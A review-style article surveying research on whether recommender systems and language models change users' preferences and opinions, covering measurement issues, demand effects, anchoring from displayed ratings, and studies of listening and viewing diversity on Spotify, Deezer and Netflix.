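# Evidence that recommender systems and language models change users' preferences and opinions

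## What counts as a change of preference, and how it is measured

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items for a user, such as videos on YouTube, posts on Instagram or songs in a weekly playlist. A language model is software that produces text in reply to text, and most people use one through a chatbot such as ChatGPT. People use both to get things they already want, but the software may also change what they want and what they think. Researchers have studied this possibility for more than twenty years with recommenders and for only a few years with chatbots.

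A recommender logs what each user plays, skips or buys, predicts which items the user is most likely to choose next, and puts those at the top. One common method, collaborative filtering, assumes that people who behaved alike in the past share tastes. If many fans of one singer also play a certain pianist, the system will recommend the pianist to the singer's other fans. Platforms once relied more on users' own ratings, but according to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), the industry has largely dropped them because they predict behaviour less well than records of past behaviour do.

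A language model writes its replies rather than ranking items from a catalogue. It composes each reply one word fragment at a time, picking fragments that are probable given the conversation so far. Its developers have usually trained it further on people's judgements of which replies are better. People use it to answer questions, draft emails and suggest what to read, so it can present options, as a recommender does, and also make arguments.

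### Four things that can change

Suppose Ana listens mostly to pop. In March her streaming service starts recommending jazz, and jazz rises from 5% to 30% of her plays. In June the service stops recommending it.

Perhaps Ana hasn't changed. She takes what is at the top of the screen, and for three months that was jazz. In this case, which we call a changed menu, she picks differently because the service shows her different things.

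Or she may have learned something about jazz. She used to think it was all long instrumental solos, and the recommendations showed her that much of it has singers, whom she has always liked. Her belief about jazz has changed, and so have her choices, but she likes singers as much as she did in February.

She may also have come to think that the city should subsidise its jazz club. That is a change of opinion, meaning a change in her stated view on a question, policy or candidate. Her opinion and her listening can each change without the other.

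In the remaining case, Ana's preference itself has changed, and she likes the sound of jazz more than she did. She would now choose differently even with the same menu and information she had in February.

If she stops listening to jazz in June, the menu is the most likely explanation for her earlier listening. If she continues, that is better evidence that her preference changed, but not proof, because a changed belief or a saved playlist she hasn't edited would also keep her listening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences distinguishes a preference, which is a state of mind, from a choice, which is an action. It also distinguishes between preference changes that follow from new beliefs and changes in what a person basically values, though few experiments can separate these two cleanly.

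*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses a small model that precisely distinguishes a user's preferences from the menu of items they are shown. The user's preferences at time *t* are a list of numbers, *u*, with one weight for each trait an item can have. Each item is a list of the same length, *x*, with a score for each trait. The item's value to the user is *u · x*, the sum of each weight multiplied by the matching score. The recommender shows the user a list of items, called a slate, and the user picks one.

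Suppose Ana's weights in February are 1 for jazz and 3 for pop, so a pure jazz track is worth 1 to her and a pure pop track is worth 3. From a slate with both, she chooses pop. From a slate with only jazz, she chooses jazz, but her weights are still 1 and 3. Her preference has changed only if the weights change, for example to 4 for jazz and 3 for pop. As long as the slate contains only jazz, the play log is the same whether or not her weights have changed.

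### Why it matters for training

The distinction matters most when a system's training depends on signals that it can alter. Carroll and colleagues point out that the usual measures of engagement do not detect preference change, because a recommender that had completely overwritten a user's tastes would still score well if the user kept clicking. Some tastes are also easier to serve, because the catalogue holds more for them or because keen fans click more than lukewarm ones. Training for long-run engagement can therefore reward recommendations that move people toward those tastes. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) adds that a recommender predicts better when its users become more predictable. A recommender can shift preferences in these ways without any engineer intending it.

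Replacing engagement with a better target doesn't settle which preferences a system should serve. Most work on training AI assumes one fixed reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are for the person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) instead uses a family of reward functions, which can score the same event differently. For example, if Ana comes to love jazz after three months of jazz recommendations, an evening of Coltrane scores poorly by her old tastes and highly by her new ones. The paper compares eight natural ways to decide which tastes the system should serve, and each either can fail to avoid undesirable influence or is impractically cautious.

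All of that concerns what training could reward. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence occurs in practice.

### Ratings, clicks and prices

Researchers cannot observe preferences directly. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, as in a star rating, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from choices such as clicks. Willingness to pay, the most a person would give for an item, is a revealed preference if real money changes hands and a stated one if not.

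These measures often disagree, and *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews a long line of research on why. People hold several layers of preference at once, from passing urges to long-term commitments, and different measures can capture different layers. For example, Ana might give a Coltrane album five stars because she admires it and likes to think of herself as someone who plays it, but click on pop while washing up. She would pay nothing extra for either, since her subscription covers both. It would be odd to say that one of these measures shows her real preference and the others are mistaken.

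People also work out many of their answers on the spot, from the wording of the question and the options they are comparing, so the order of their preferences can depend on whether they are asked to choose, rate or price. Even two questions about price can get different answers. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024), 236 students put a value on a lottery with a one-in-ten chance of winning $10. On average, they would pay $1.86 to get it but wanted $3.15 to give it up.

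Clicks are a limited measure of preference because people can click only on what is available. Survey answers can reflect a wish for privacy or status as much as the taste in question. To conclude from higher ratings that people now like something more, a study therefore needs support from another measure, ideally one in which participants lose something if they answer wrongly.

### Three tests for a study

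Did the researchers randomise exposure, meaning what the system actually put in front of people? Without that, self-selection can pass for influence. Self-selection is users choosing content that fits tastes they already had. Ana may have gone to a concert with a friend in February and started playing jazz on her own, after which the service picked up the pattern and recommended more. Her taste and her recommendations would then rise together, with the concert behind both. (Some researchers try to strip self-selection out of usage data afterwards, at the price of further assumptions.)

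A randomised test assigns people to groups by chance. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that, with random assignment, differences between the groups' answers reflect the treatment plus some random noise. The comparison group also accounts for changes that would have happened without the treatment, since Ana might have tired of pop by June anyway. A survey experiment runs this test within a questionnaire, usually in one short paid session. A field experiment runs it while people use a real or realistic product in daily life, which is slower and more expensive but generally reveals more about ordinary use.

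A study gives better evidence of a change in preference if it measures the outcome outside the recommender system. Ana's play count, taken while jazz fills her home screen, largely measures the home screen. A purchase or a choice from a neutral list would be a better measure of her taste. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured both viewing and opinions, using a site built to resemble YouTube. Some participants got recommendations that leaned three to one toward the side of the video they had just watched, and others got an even split. Among participants with firm views, the slanted lists moved the share of videos from their own side by 6 percentage points for liberals and 12 for conservatives. Clicking at random would have moved it by about 12 points. Views on gun control and the minimum wage had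 barely changed in the survey afterwards, although someone with only the viewing logs could have reported a substantial effect.

A later follow-up helps show whether a change lasted, because answers given straight after a treatment mix lasting change with a reaction to the moment. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American adults talk politics with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican. Some of these conversations made people feel less hostile to the other party. At least four weeks later, nearly all the differences between the groups had gone, and the researchers treat their immediate results as upper bounds on lasting change. It seems right to read the results of any study without a follow-up the same way.

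A study that fails one of these tests can still be useful. For example, a one-session experiment with no follow-up survey can show that an effect is possible, but not that it happens in everyday use.

### Reading the size of an effect

Studies use different scales, so researchers compare their results in standard deviations (SD). The SD is roughly how far a typical answer is from the group's average. Suppose 1,000 people rate their liking for jazz from 0 to 100, and the SD of their answers is 20. A random half then spends a month with a jazz-heavy recommender. At the end, that half averages 54 and the other half averages 50. The effect is 4 points, or 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2 SD. If the answers had been closer together, with an SD of 10, the same 4 points would be 0.4 SD.

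If the ratings follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 SD moves someone from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. This shift is an average, so everyone may have moved by 4 points, or one person in ten by 40 and the rest not at all.

Many experiments report an intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being assigned to a condition, whether or not the person received or followed it. If only half of the jazz group opened the app, the intention-to-treat effect is still 4 points, but the people who opened it may have moved by 8. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, argue that results from online survey experiments are closer to intention-to-treat effects than they look, because many respondents never take in the material the survey shows them.

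### Demand effects

A demand effect occurs when participants give the answer they think the researchers want. This is a natural concern here, because participants can guess what the study is about if a chatbot argues for a higher minimum wage for ten minutes and they are then asked about the minimum wage.

Mummolo and Peterson tested whether participants who know a study's hypothesis change their behavior to support it. They repeated five published political science experiments in online surveys with more than 12,000 respondents, and told a random portion of them what the experiment was for. In one experiment, people chose between news items from Fox News, MSNBC and USA Today, and some of them first read that the purpose was to see whether people prefer outlets friendly to their own party. Reading this raised the share who could later pick the hypothesis from a list by 19 percentage points.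 But the experimental effects were no larger among participants who had been told the purpose.

The two researchers then offered some respondents 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. The offer raised one effect by 14 percentage points and another by about 5 among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. It made no detectable difference in samples from a commercial survey firm.

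Some respondents may still work out the hypothesis unaided. Those who had guessed correctly in one experiment showed an effect 6 points larger in the next than other respondents did, a gap that chance could explain. Mummolo and Peterson nevertheless treated the gap as real. Since about 38% of respondents guessed correctly, it would inflate the average effect by two to three points, for example from 18 to 21. They then subtracted three points from each of 40 effects in other researchers' survey experiments, and only two lost statistical significance.

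Their conclusion is that demand effects are unlikely to mislead except where the true effect is very small. For research on recommenders and opinions that is a large exception. The few shifts in policy attitudes that Liu and colleagues did detect came to between 3 and 5 points on a 100-point scale, about the size of the worst-case bias. (Their participants had little to go on, admittedly, since nobody saw the other group's recommendations.)

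Experiments in economics point to a similar magnitude. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) deliberately changed what participants believed the researchers wanted, and used the responses to bound the possible distortion. Over 11 standard tasks the bounds averaged 0.13 SD, or 2.6 points on Ana's jazz scale. Winichakul and colleagues made a stronger request, asking participants to do them "a favor" by choosing higher or lower than they normally would, and compared groups that had received opposite requests. Effects with a known direction still appeared, but in the one task where earlier research predicted no effect, the requests created a false one in the larger online samples. These choices involved real money, so obliging the experimenter cost participants something, whereas agreeing with a chatbot on a questionnaire costs nothing.

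The most recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that these effects are probably limited and that good study design is normally enough to deal with them. Overall, the evidence indicates that demand effects could plausibly explain a two-point shift in opinion, but probably not a ten-point one.

The choice of control group matters a lot in chatbot studies. Kim and colleagues note that participants can guess the purpose more easily when one group talks to a chatbot and the other only fills in a survey. In their experiment, everyone talked to a chatbot, and only its party and stance varied. They also presented the follow-up survey as an unrelated study, which gave participants less reason to repeat an answer out of politeness.

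## How a displayed recommendation affects users' own ratings

Many recommender systems display a predicted rating next to each item, such as "we think you'd give this 4 stars". After watching or listening, users can give their own ratings, which the system learns from. This works well only if the prediction doesn't influence the user's rating. If Ana would have given an album 3 stars but gives it 3.5 because her streaming service predicted 4, her recorded rating reflects both her taste and the prediction.

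Psychologists call this effect anchoring. People asked for a number often start from one they have just seen and adjust it in the direction that seems right, but not far enough. In a 1970s experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked participants to estimate quantities such as the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. Higher numbers on the wheel led to higher estimates, although everyone could see that the number was random. Unlike the United Nations question, how much someone likes an album has no correct answer, so researchers can only compare the ratings of people who saw different numbers, or none.

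Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, asked users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, to re-rate films they had rated before. Those who saw no prediction mostly repeated their earlier rating. Others saw a "prediction" that was actually their old rating raised or lowered by one point, and their new ratings tended to move in the same direction. Users could also detect when a system was manipulating its predictions. But they were rating films from memory, so the displayed number may simply have filled in for what they had forgotten.

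### Television programmes and jokes

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) ran three laboratory experiments, reported in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, in which people rated something they had only just seen. This largely removed memory as a factor.

In the first, 206 people watched at least 20 minutes of the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Most of them were shown a rating of 1.5 or 4.5, which the researchers had assigned at random but presented as a recommender's prediction for them. A control group that saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 on average. Among people who saw the prediction before the episode, those shown 4.5 gave it 3.48 on average and those shown 1.5 gave it 2.78. The gap of 0.70 stars is about 0.7 SD, which is a large effect for showing people one number.

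Two other groups saw the number only after the episode had finished, and the gap between them was 0.55 stars. The researchers told two more groups that the recommender was in early development and its prediction was tentative. The gap between those groups fell to 0.25 stars, which could be due to chance.

The researchers concluded that seeing a number does not fully explain the effect, because people also consider how reliable the system seems. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak, with about 30 people per group. The gaps for the "reliable" and "unreliable" systems differ by 0.45 stars, with a standard error of about 0.35, so chance could also explain the difference.

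For the second experiment, the researchers built a working recommender from the ratings collected in the first. Each of 197 new participants watched an episode of a show they had never seen, for which the system predicted a middling rating of 2.5 to 3.5. Before the episode, each person saw the true prediction, the prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, or no prediction. Since people watched different shows, the researchers subtracted the system's true prediction from each person's rating. The difference averaged +0.40 for people who had seen a raised prediction and −0.12 for those who had seen a lowered one. Seeing the true prediction made no difference compared with seeing none.

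In the third experiment, 61 people each rated 50 jokes so that the recommender could predict their ratings of others. They then rated 40 more jokes, each shown with a predicted rating. The researchers had moved 30 of these predictions up or down by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 stars. Participants' ratings shifted in the same direction, by about 0.35 stars for each star of alteration. The correlation between the alteration and a person's rating averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so some participants followed the predictions closely and others not at all.

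| What people rated | Displayed predictions compared | Gap between users' ratings (stars) | Gap per displayed star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitcom, number shown before | 4.5 and 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Sitcom, number shown after | 4.5 and 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Sitcom, number shown before, system described as unproven | 4.5 and 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Various shows | True prediction +1.5 and −1.5 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
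| Jokes | True prediction +1.5 and −1.5 | 1.06 | 0.35 |

Demand effects may contribute to the gaps, because anyone told that a system predicts they will give 4.5 stars can see what answer would fit. But in the first two experiments, the gaps when the system sounded reliable were between 0.5 and 0.7 SD, roughly four to five times the average bound of 0.13 SD that de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth found for demand effects in economics experiments.

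However, the gaps come from predictions three stars apart, and ordinary recommenders are rarely that wrong. One that the same researchers later built for songs was typically off by about 0.78 stars, according to the appendix to their 2018 paper on song prices. If a rating moves 0.17 to 0.35 stars for each star of error in the prediction, an error of that size would move it by about 0.13 to 0.27 stars.

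### Enjoyment or the use of the scale

Suppose Ana would have given an episode 3 stars, but gives it 3.5 after seeing a prediction of 4.5. Perhaps the prediction made her expect the episode to be funny, so she laughed more. Or perhaps she enjoyed it as much as she would have anyway, was unsure whether to give it 3 stars or 3.5, and used the prediction to decide. Her rating is the same in both cases, but only in the first did the recommender change how much she liked the episode.

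Participants who saw the displayed rating only after watching the sitcom provide the best evidence of how it affects people's own ratings. It could not have changed how much they enjoyed the episode, but it still shifted their ratings by 0.55 stars, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.70-star shift among those who saw it beforehand. The researchers inferred that the anchor probably acts while people are working out their answer. That seems right, although the groups were too small to rule out that seeing a high rating first also made the episode somewhat more enjoyable.

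Displayed predictions may bias users' ratings partly because a prediction in stars is easy to copy into an answer in stars. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019) tested different ways of displaying predictions and found that this match between scales accounts for some, but not all, of the bias.

The television and joke experiments collected only one rating of each item, immediately after it was presented. A second rating some weeks later, with no prediction shown, would help most to separate the two explanations.

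### Prices and purchases

Users can't copy a star rating directly into a price, so asking for prices partly checks whether they are just repeating the rating they were shown. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), the same group ran three experiments in which participants stated the most they would pay for digital songs. Each song was shown with a star rating that participants believed predicted how much they would like it. In the first experiment, the stars were random and participants could listen to a sample. In the second, the researchers altered the predictions of a real recommender. In the third, everyone had to listen to a sample before naming a price.

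More stars led to higher prices in all three studies. The Carlson School of Management, where two of the researchers worked, put the increase at 10 to 15 percent for each extra star. A total of 169 college students took part, according to the researchers' article *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems* in MIT Sloan Management Review.

Data in the paper's appendix allow a comparison between the effect of the displayed stars and that of the students' own tastes, which the recommender estimated from their earlier ratings. In the first experiment, one extra random star raised the price a little more than half as much as one extra star of predicted liking. In the third, where everyone had heard the song, it raised the price about a quarter as much. The recommender's estimates are imperfect, which probably makes taste look less important than it is. The effect of the displayed stars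 in the third experiment did not clearly grow or fade as students worked through the songs.

So the effect isn't confined to rating scales, and it persists after some direct experience of the item. It is less clear that the students liked the songs more. A student who isn't sure what a song is worth may reasonably treat five stars as a sign that she will come to like it, which would change her belief about the song but not her taste. Hearing a sample reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it. The researchers wrote in their MIT Sloan article that recommendations "actually shape" preferences, but they measured the price people gave with the stars in front of them.

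Other researchers have studied choices instead of ratings, with mixed results. In *Investigating Mere-Presence Effects of Recommendations on the Consumer Choice Process*, Köcher, Jannach and colleagues (2016) set up imaginary online shops, one with 18 backpacks and one with 24 hotels, and asked 403 people to pick something. Half saw a randomly chosen item marked as recommended. People picked that item about as often as chance would predict, but they tended to pick something like it. When the recommended backpack weighed under 2.9 kg, the average choice weighed 2.26 kg, and when it was heavier, the average choice weighed 2.60 kg. The price of the recommended item had a similar effect in both shops. However, nobody had to buy or carry the backpack, so people could abandon a weak preference about weight without consequence.

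The effect disappeared when people could keep what they chose. Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli (2018), in *Songs of a Future Past*, gave 1,107 participants, nearly all of them university students, €1.98 to spend on songs priced at €0.99 each. The ten songs were American hits from the 1960s that almost none of them knew. Some participants saw star ratings, some saw download counts, and some got a recommendation for a second song based on their first. None of these changed which songs sold, although participants who saw such cues listened to more songs. Choices did depend on where a song appeared on the screen and on whether the songs were in a scrolling list.

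This result contradicts the laboratory findings less directly than it seems to. Participants averaged nearly 17 minutes on the site, far longer than most people spend choosing a song, so they had less need of a hint. A small change in how much someone likes a song will often leave her two favourites out of ten the same. The stars also reflected how often an earlier control group had bought each song, so they mostly pointed people toward songs that were already popular. Because the control group came first, the comparison was not fully randomised. Still, the experiment was much larger than the others and measured real purchases, and it suggests that displayed ratings matter less when people have time to judge for themselves.

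Many services show a ranked list without any numbers, or an average of other users' ratings instead of a personal prediction. The experiments with personal star predictions can't establish whether these displays affect users' own ratings, because a ranked list gives users no number to start from and an average describes other people's tastes, not the user's. Adomavicius and colleagues published separate papers on the two displays in 2021.

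### How anchored ratings contaminate the data

Even if anchoring changes only the answer and leaves enjoyment alone, it causes trouble for the recommender, which learns from the answers. Suppose Ana would give an album 2 stars if left to herself, and her streaming service predicts 4. The prediction is wrong by 2 stars. The service displays it, and Ana's rating moves toward it by 0.35 stars for each star of difference, as in the joke experiment:

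2 + 0.35 × (4 − 2) = 2.7

The service compares its prediction of 4 with Ana's rating of 2.7 and records an error of 1.3. If it had hidden the prediction, it would have recorded an error of 2. Displaying the prediction reduced the measured error by 35% without making the prediction a better guide to Ana's taste. An engineer comparing two versions of the system could therefore prefer the worse one if users saw only that version's predictions.

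The rating of 2.7 then goes into the training data, where it can also cause errors involving other users. Suppose another user, Ben, would give the album 3 stars, but the service predicts 2 for him. With the same pull, he gives it 2.65. Collaborative filtering matches users with similar ratings, and Ana's and Ben's ratings of this album are now nearly identical, though their own opinions of it differ by a full star. The service may therefore start recommending Ben's favourites to Ana. Over many rounds, such errors could accumulate or cancel out, depending on how the system learns.

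Cosley and colleagues also warned in 2003 that someone who wants an item to do well could raise its predicted ratings, which could lead users to rate it higher themselves. A retailer could do this with a product it wants to sell.

One remedy is to correct the ratings afterwards, and *De-biasing User Preference Ratings in Recommender Systems* explores an algorithm that does this. In the simplest version of the idea, the service knows that it displayed 4 and assumes a pull of 0.35, so it can work backwards from Ana's 2.7:

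(2.7 − 0.35 × 4) ÷ 0.65 = 2

This recovers her unaided rating exactly, but only because the assumed pull is right for her. Some people in the joke experiment showed no pull. If Ana were one of them, 2.7 would be her own opinion of the album, and the correction would wrongly lower it to 2. A service could estimate each user's pull by randomly hiding or altering some predictions, as the researchers did, but users would then sometimes see no prediction, or one the service knew to be wrong.

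## Music and video streaming: does recommendation narrow what people consume?

A recommender that keeps suggesting things similar to what someone has just played could gradually narrow the range of what they play. Eli Pariser called this the "filter bubble" in a 2011 book. People usually worry about its effect on politics, but some of the largest studies are about music, podcasts and films.

### Measuring how varied someone's listening is

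To measure variety, researchers need to know how similar songs are. A simple count would score two Beatles songs the same as a funk song and a Gregorian chant. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) uses a song embedding, which gives each song a position in space, written as a list of 40 numbers. Spotify computes these positions from more than 850 million playlists, most of them built by users. An algorithm called word2vec adjusts the numbers to better predict each song from the songs around it in a playlist. Songs that often appear in the same playlists end up close together.

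The researchers then gave each listener a generalist-specialist score, or GS-score. They took the average position of the songs she had played, *μ*, counting each song as many times as she played it. The score is the average similarity between her songs and *μ*:

GS = (1 / Σ*wⱼ*) × Σ *wⱼ* (*sⱼ · μ*) / (‖*sⱼ*‖ ‖*μ*‖)

Here *sⱼ* is the position of song *j*, *wⱼ* is the number of times she played it, and the double bars mean the length of an arrow from zero to that position. The fraction on the right is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two arrows pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles, so a high score means narrow listening.

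Suppose positions have two numbers instead of 40. Ben plays two pop songs equally often, one at (1, 0) and one at (0.8, 0.6). His average is (0.9, 0.3), and each song has a similarity of 0.95 with it, so his score is 0.95. Ana plays the pop song at (1, 0) and a jazz song at (0, 1) equally often. Her average is (0.5, 0.5), and each song has a similarity of 0.71 with it, so her score is 0.71. Ben is the specialist because his score is higher.

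Before Ana's service started recommending jazz, it made up 5% of her plays, which also gives a score of 0.95. At 30%, her score would be 0.76. Recommendation therefore made her listening more varied, but the score is based only on plays, so we can't tell from it whether her taste changed.

### Chosen songs and recommended songs

Anderson and colleagues, who all worked with Spotify, analysed four weeks of listening by more than 100 million subscribers in July 2019, about 70 billion plays. They called a play "organic" if it came from a search, the user's own collection or another user's playlist, and "programmed" if it came from a personalised playlist, a curated playlist or a radio station that Spotify generates from one song. They scored the variety of each user's organic and programmed listening separately, and for the vast majority of users, programmed listening was less varied.

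This doesn't show that the recommender narrowed anyone's listening. A radio station that starts from one song is meant to play similar songs, and people may choose it when they want that. As Anderson and colleagues point out, users could be getting the familiar music they want from recommendations and exploring on their own. Some of the gap may also come from how the score is calculated, because anyone who plays a single song gets a score of 1, and small samples of songs tend to score high. With about 700 plays per user, however, this should matter mainly for people who hardly used the recommendations.

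The researchers also followed users for a year and found that the variety of each user's listening was fairly stable. Variety scores from July 2018 had a correlation of 0.72 with scores one month later and 0.56 with scores a year later. Compared with users whose listening narrowed, those whose listening broadened had shifted away from programmed listening and toward their own playlists and collections. The recommender may have been limiting the variety of what they heard, or they may equally have become curious about new music and searched for it.

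The paper includes a randomised experiment, but it measured plays and skips, not whether anyone's listening became narrower. For one week, 540,000 users of the free service who opened playlists such as "All Out 80s" got songs ranked in one of three ways: by popularity, by closeness to the user's average position, or by a neural network that predicted whether the user would finish the song. Specialists played 26% more songs, and generalists 10% more, when songs were ranked by closeness instead of popularity.

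These results bear on the concern that recommenders benefit from predictable users. A system trained only on plays would do best with specialists, who listen to a narrow range of music. But specialists were up to 25 percentage points more likely than equally active generalists to leave Spotify within a year. It isn't clear whether variety keeps people subscribed or whether keen music fans both explore more and stay longer. If variety does keep them subscribed, a subscription service has a reason not to narrow its users' listening.

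### A randomised experiment with podcasts

In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues randomised the podcast recommendations shown to 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, all of them had a row called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home screen. Spotify randomised users in groups. Half of the groups saw ten podcasts that a neural network had picked for each user, mainly based on the music they played. The other half saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country. The experiment therefore compared more and less personalised recommendations, and had no group without recommendations.

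Personal recommendations increased the number of people who played any podcast by 36%, and podcast plays per user by 29%.

Holtz and colleagues used Shannon entropy to measure the variety in each user's podcast plays. If *s* is the share of a person's plays in a category, such as comedy or true crime, entropy is −Σ *s* ln *s* over the 13 categories. It is 0 if all plays are in one category and increases as they spread out. Among people who played at least one podcast, entropy was about 11.5% lower with personalized recommendations.

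The researchers measured variety across users by calculating how far each listener's mix of categories was from the average listener's mix. This distance rose by about 6%, so listening differed more from person to person even though each person's own listening became more uniform.

Recommendations can narrow each person's listening while making different people's listening less alike. Suppose Ana and Ben both start from the popular list, and each divides their listening equally between comedy and news. Their mixes are identical, and each has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. Personal recommendations then lead Ana to play only comedy and Ben to play only true crime. Each mix now has an entropy of 0, and the two no longer overlap.

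The opposite can happen too. Holtz and colleagues give the example of four users who each play one item, A, B, C or D, until a recommender gets all of them to play A and B. Each person's consumption is now more varied, but no one plays C or D. They contrast their results with a 2019 experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, in which a recommender kept variety within each user the same or raised it slightly, but reduced variety across users. Whether recommendation reduces diversity therefore depends on whether diversity is measured within each user or across users.

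The fall within users is less certain than the sample size suggests. Personal recommendations attracted listeners who would otherwise have played no podcasts, so the listeners in the two groups were not quite comparable. The researchers therefore made a separate estimate for people who would have listened either way, and again found a fall of about 11%, but this estimate relies on extra statistical assumptions. When they counted everyone, with an entropy of 0 for people who played no podcasts, average entropy rose by 21%.

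The other problem is that many people played very few podcasts. Those drawn in by the personal list played about 1.5 each. If someone plays only one podcast, their entropy depends entirely on how many category tags its creator gave it. Entropy is 0 with one tag and 1.39 with four. Holtz and colleagues could not tell how much of the fall in entropy came from podcasts with fewer tags.

The experiment changed only the home screen, but it also affected what people played elsewhere in the app. Plays from outside the home screen rose by 10%, and their entropy was 3% lower, compared with 18% lower for plays from the home screen. The researchers suggest that personalised recommendations may be able to affect preferences. But someone who finds a podcast on the home screen and returns to it through her library would produce the same pattern without any change of taste. After the experiment ended, the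 effects on plays and on both kinds of variety shrank quickly, and some disappeared. That looks more like a response to what was on offer than a change in preferences, although the recommendations lasted only two weeks, and the row showing them disappeared as soon as a user had played or followed a podcast.

### The choice of comparison

Holtz and colleagues compared two kinds of recommendation, but the results look quite different when streaming is compared with how people listened before it. Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg (2018), in *Changing Their Tune*, followed 507 people who started using Spotify and compared them with similar people who did not. Their data came from a service that recorded users' listening on many players, so they could see whether Spotify added to people's listening or just replaced iTunes. Six to twelve months after people joined, their total listening was 49% higher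 than it would otherwise have been. They also played more artists, songs and genres, and spread their plays more evenly over artists. They typically played each new song fewer times, but played their best discoveries more.

These people chose to join Spotify, so they may have been about to broaden their listening anyway. The researchers compared changes over time instead of levels, which removes fixed differences between people. But a new interest in music could still have led someone both to subscribe and to listen more broadly. A more important problem is that Spotify also gave subscribers millions of songs at no extra cost per song. Datta and colleagues measured the effect of joining Spotify as a whole, so access to those songs could have broadened listening a lot even if the recommender narrowed it a little.

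*Does Music Streaming Favor the Mainstream?*, a research summary from the Marketing Science Institute, reports, however, that streaming services appear to make listeners more alike by favouring promoted artists, while overall diversity stays about the same. This is compatible with the podcast experiment. Two people who used to listen to their own record collections may become more alike when they join the same service, but still differ more than if the service had shown everyone the same popular list.

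Some people gain more variety than others. Datta and colleagues found that people whose consumption had little variety before they joined a platform typically broadened it more. But Coavoux and Aussant (2025), in *Streaming Platforms, Filter Bubbles, and Cultural Inequalities*, found that platforms widened the gap between social groups in how varied their consumption is, even though the study's evidence went against the filter-bubble thesis.

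Shakespeare and Roth (2021), in *Tracing Affordance and Item Adoption on Music Streaming Platforms*, followed 2,701 regular users of Deezer, a French streaming service, for about two years. Those who relied most on algorithmic recommendations had slightly more varied listening, and repeated songs less, than those who mostly chose their own songs. The average distance between songs, in an embedding based on sound, was 0.30 for the first group and 0.28 for the second. This seems to be the opposite of the Spotify result, but Anderson and colleagues compared two kinds of listening by the same person, while Shakespeare and Roth compared different people. Someone could use recommendations for a narrow part of their listening and still listen more broadly overall than someone who mostly chooses their own songs.

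Shakespeare and Roth also tracked songs that users first heard through a recommendation and later played by choice. If Ana saves a song from a recommended playlist and plays it from her library for a year, nearly all of those plays count as her own choice. When the researchers credited such plays to the original recommendation, every group of users turned out to depend more on recommendations than it had seemed. Organic listening is therefore a poor guide to what people would play without a recommender. (It isn't proof of influence either, since Ana may also have heard the song on the radio.)

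Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues (2021) found in *Follow the guides* that algorithmic recommendations and playlists from human editors can have opposite effects on the variety of music people listen to, depending on the user. Anderson and colleagues had grouped both together as programmed listening.

### Visibility and taste on Netflix

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, tried to separate the effect of recommendation from the appeal of the films and series themselves. The team, which consisted of Netflix employees and a paid contractor, built a model of what two million American users chose to watch from about 7,000 titles. In the model, the value of a title to a viewer is

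*A · B* + *β* + chance

where *A · B* combines the viewer's weights with the title's traits, like *u · x* in the model by Carroll and colleagues. The bonus *β* applies only when the title is among the viewer's recommendations.

Suppose a viewer has a 0.1% chance of watching a documentary today, and a recommendation adds a bonus of 1.1. In this kind of model, the bonus multiplies a small chance by about e^1.1, or 3, so her chance rises to 0.3% even though her weights haven't changed. She may not have known that the documentary existed, or she may take the recommendation as a sign that it is good. In the paper's estimates, recommending a title also roughly triples the chance that an average viewer watches it.

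To check the model, Netflix ran a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. Each group saw more titles from one category, such as films or shows in a particular language, in place of a random selection of other titles. The researchers measured "diversion ratios", the share of viewing lost by less visible titles that moved to another title. If a set of titles loses 100 viewings and another title gains 20 of them, the diversion ratio to that title is 0.2. The model's diversion ratios had a correlation of 0.86 with those from the experiment.

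Changing what is visible changes what people watch, and a model with a simple visibility bonus can predict these changes well. The experiment wasn't designed to test whether people who saw more films came to like films more. The model lets a viewer's weights change with what she has watched, but Zielnicki and colleagues did not try to separate any effect of watching from tastes she already had.

A viewer to whom Netflix recommends a title is much more likely to watch it than an average viewer who doesn't get the recommendation. By the study's estimate, about 51% of that difference would exist without the recommendation, because Netflix picks people who already want to watch the title. Another 7% is the effect a recommendation would have on an average viewer, and the remaining 42% arises because Netflix picks people who respond more strongly than average. An observer with only the viewing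 logs would attribute the whole difference to the recommender and overstate its effect by about a factor of two.

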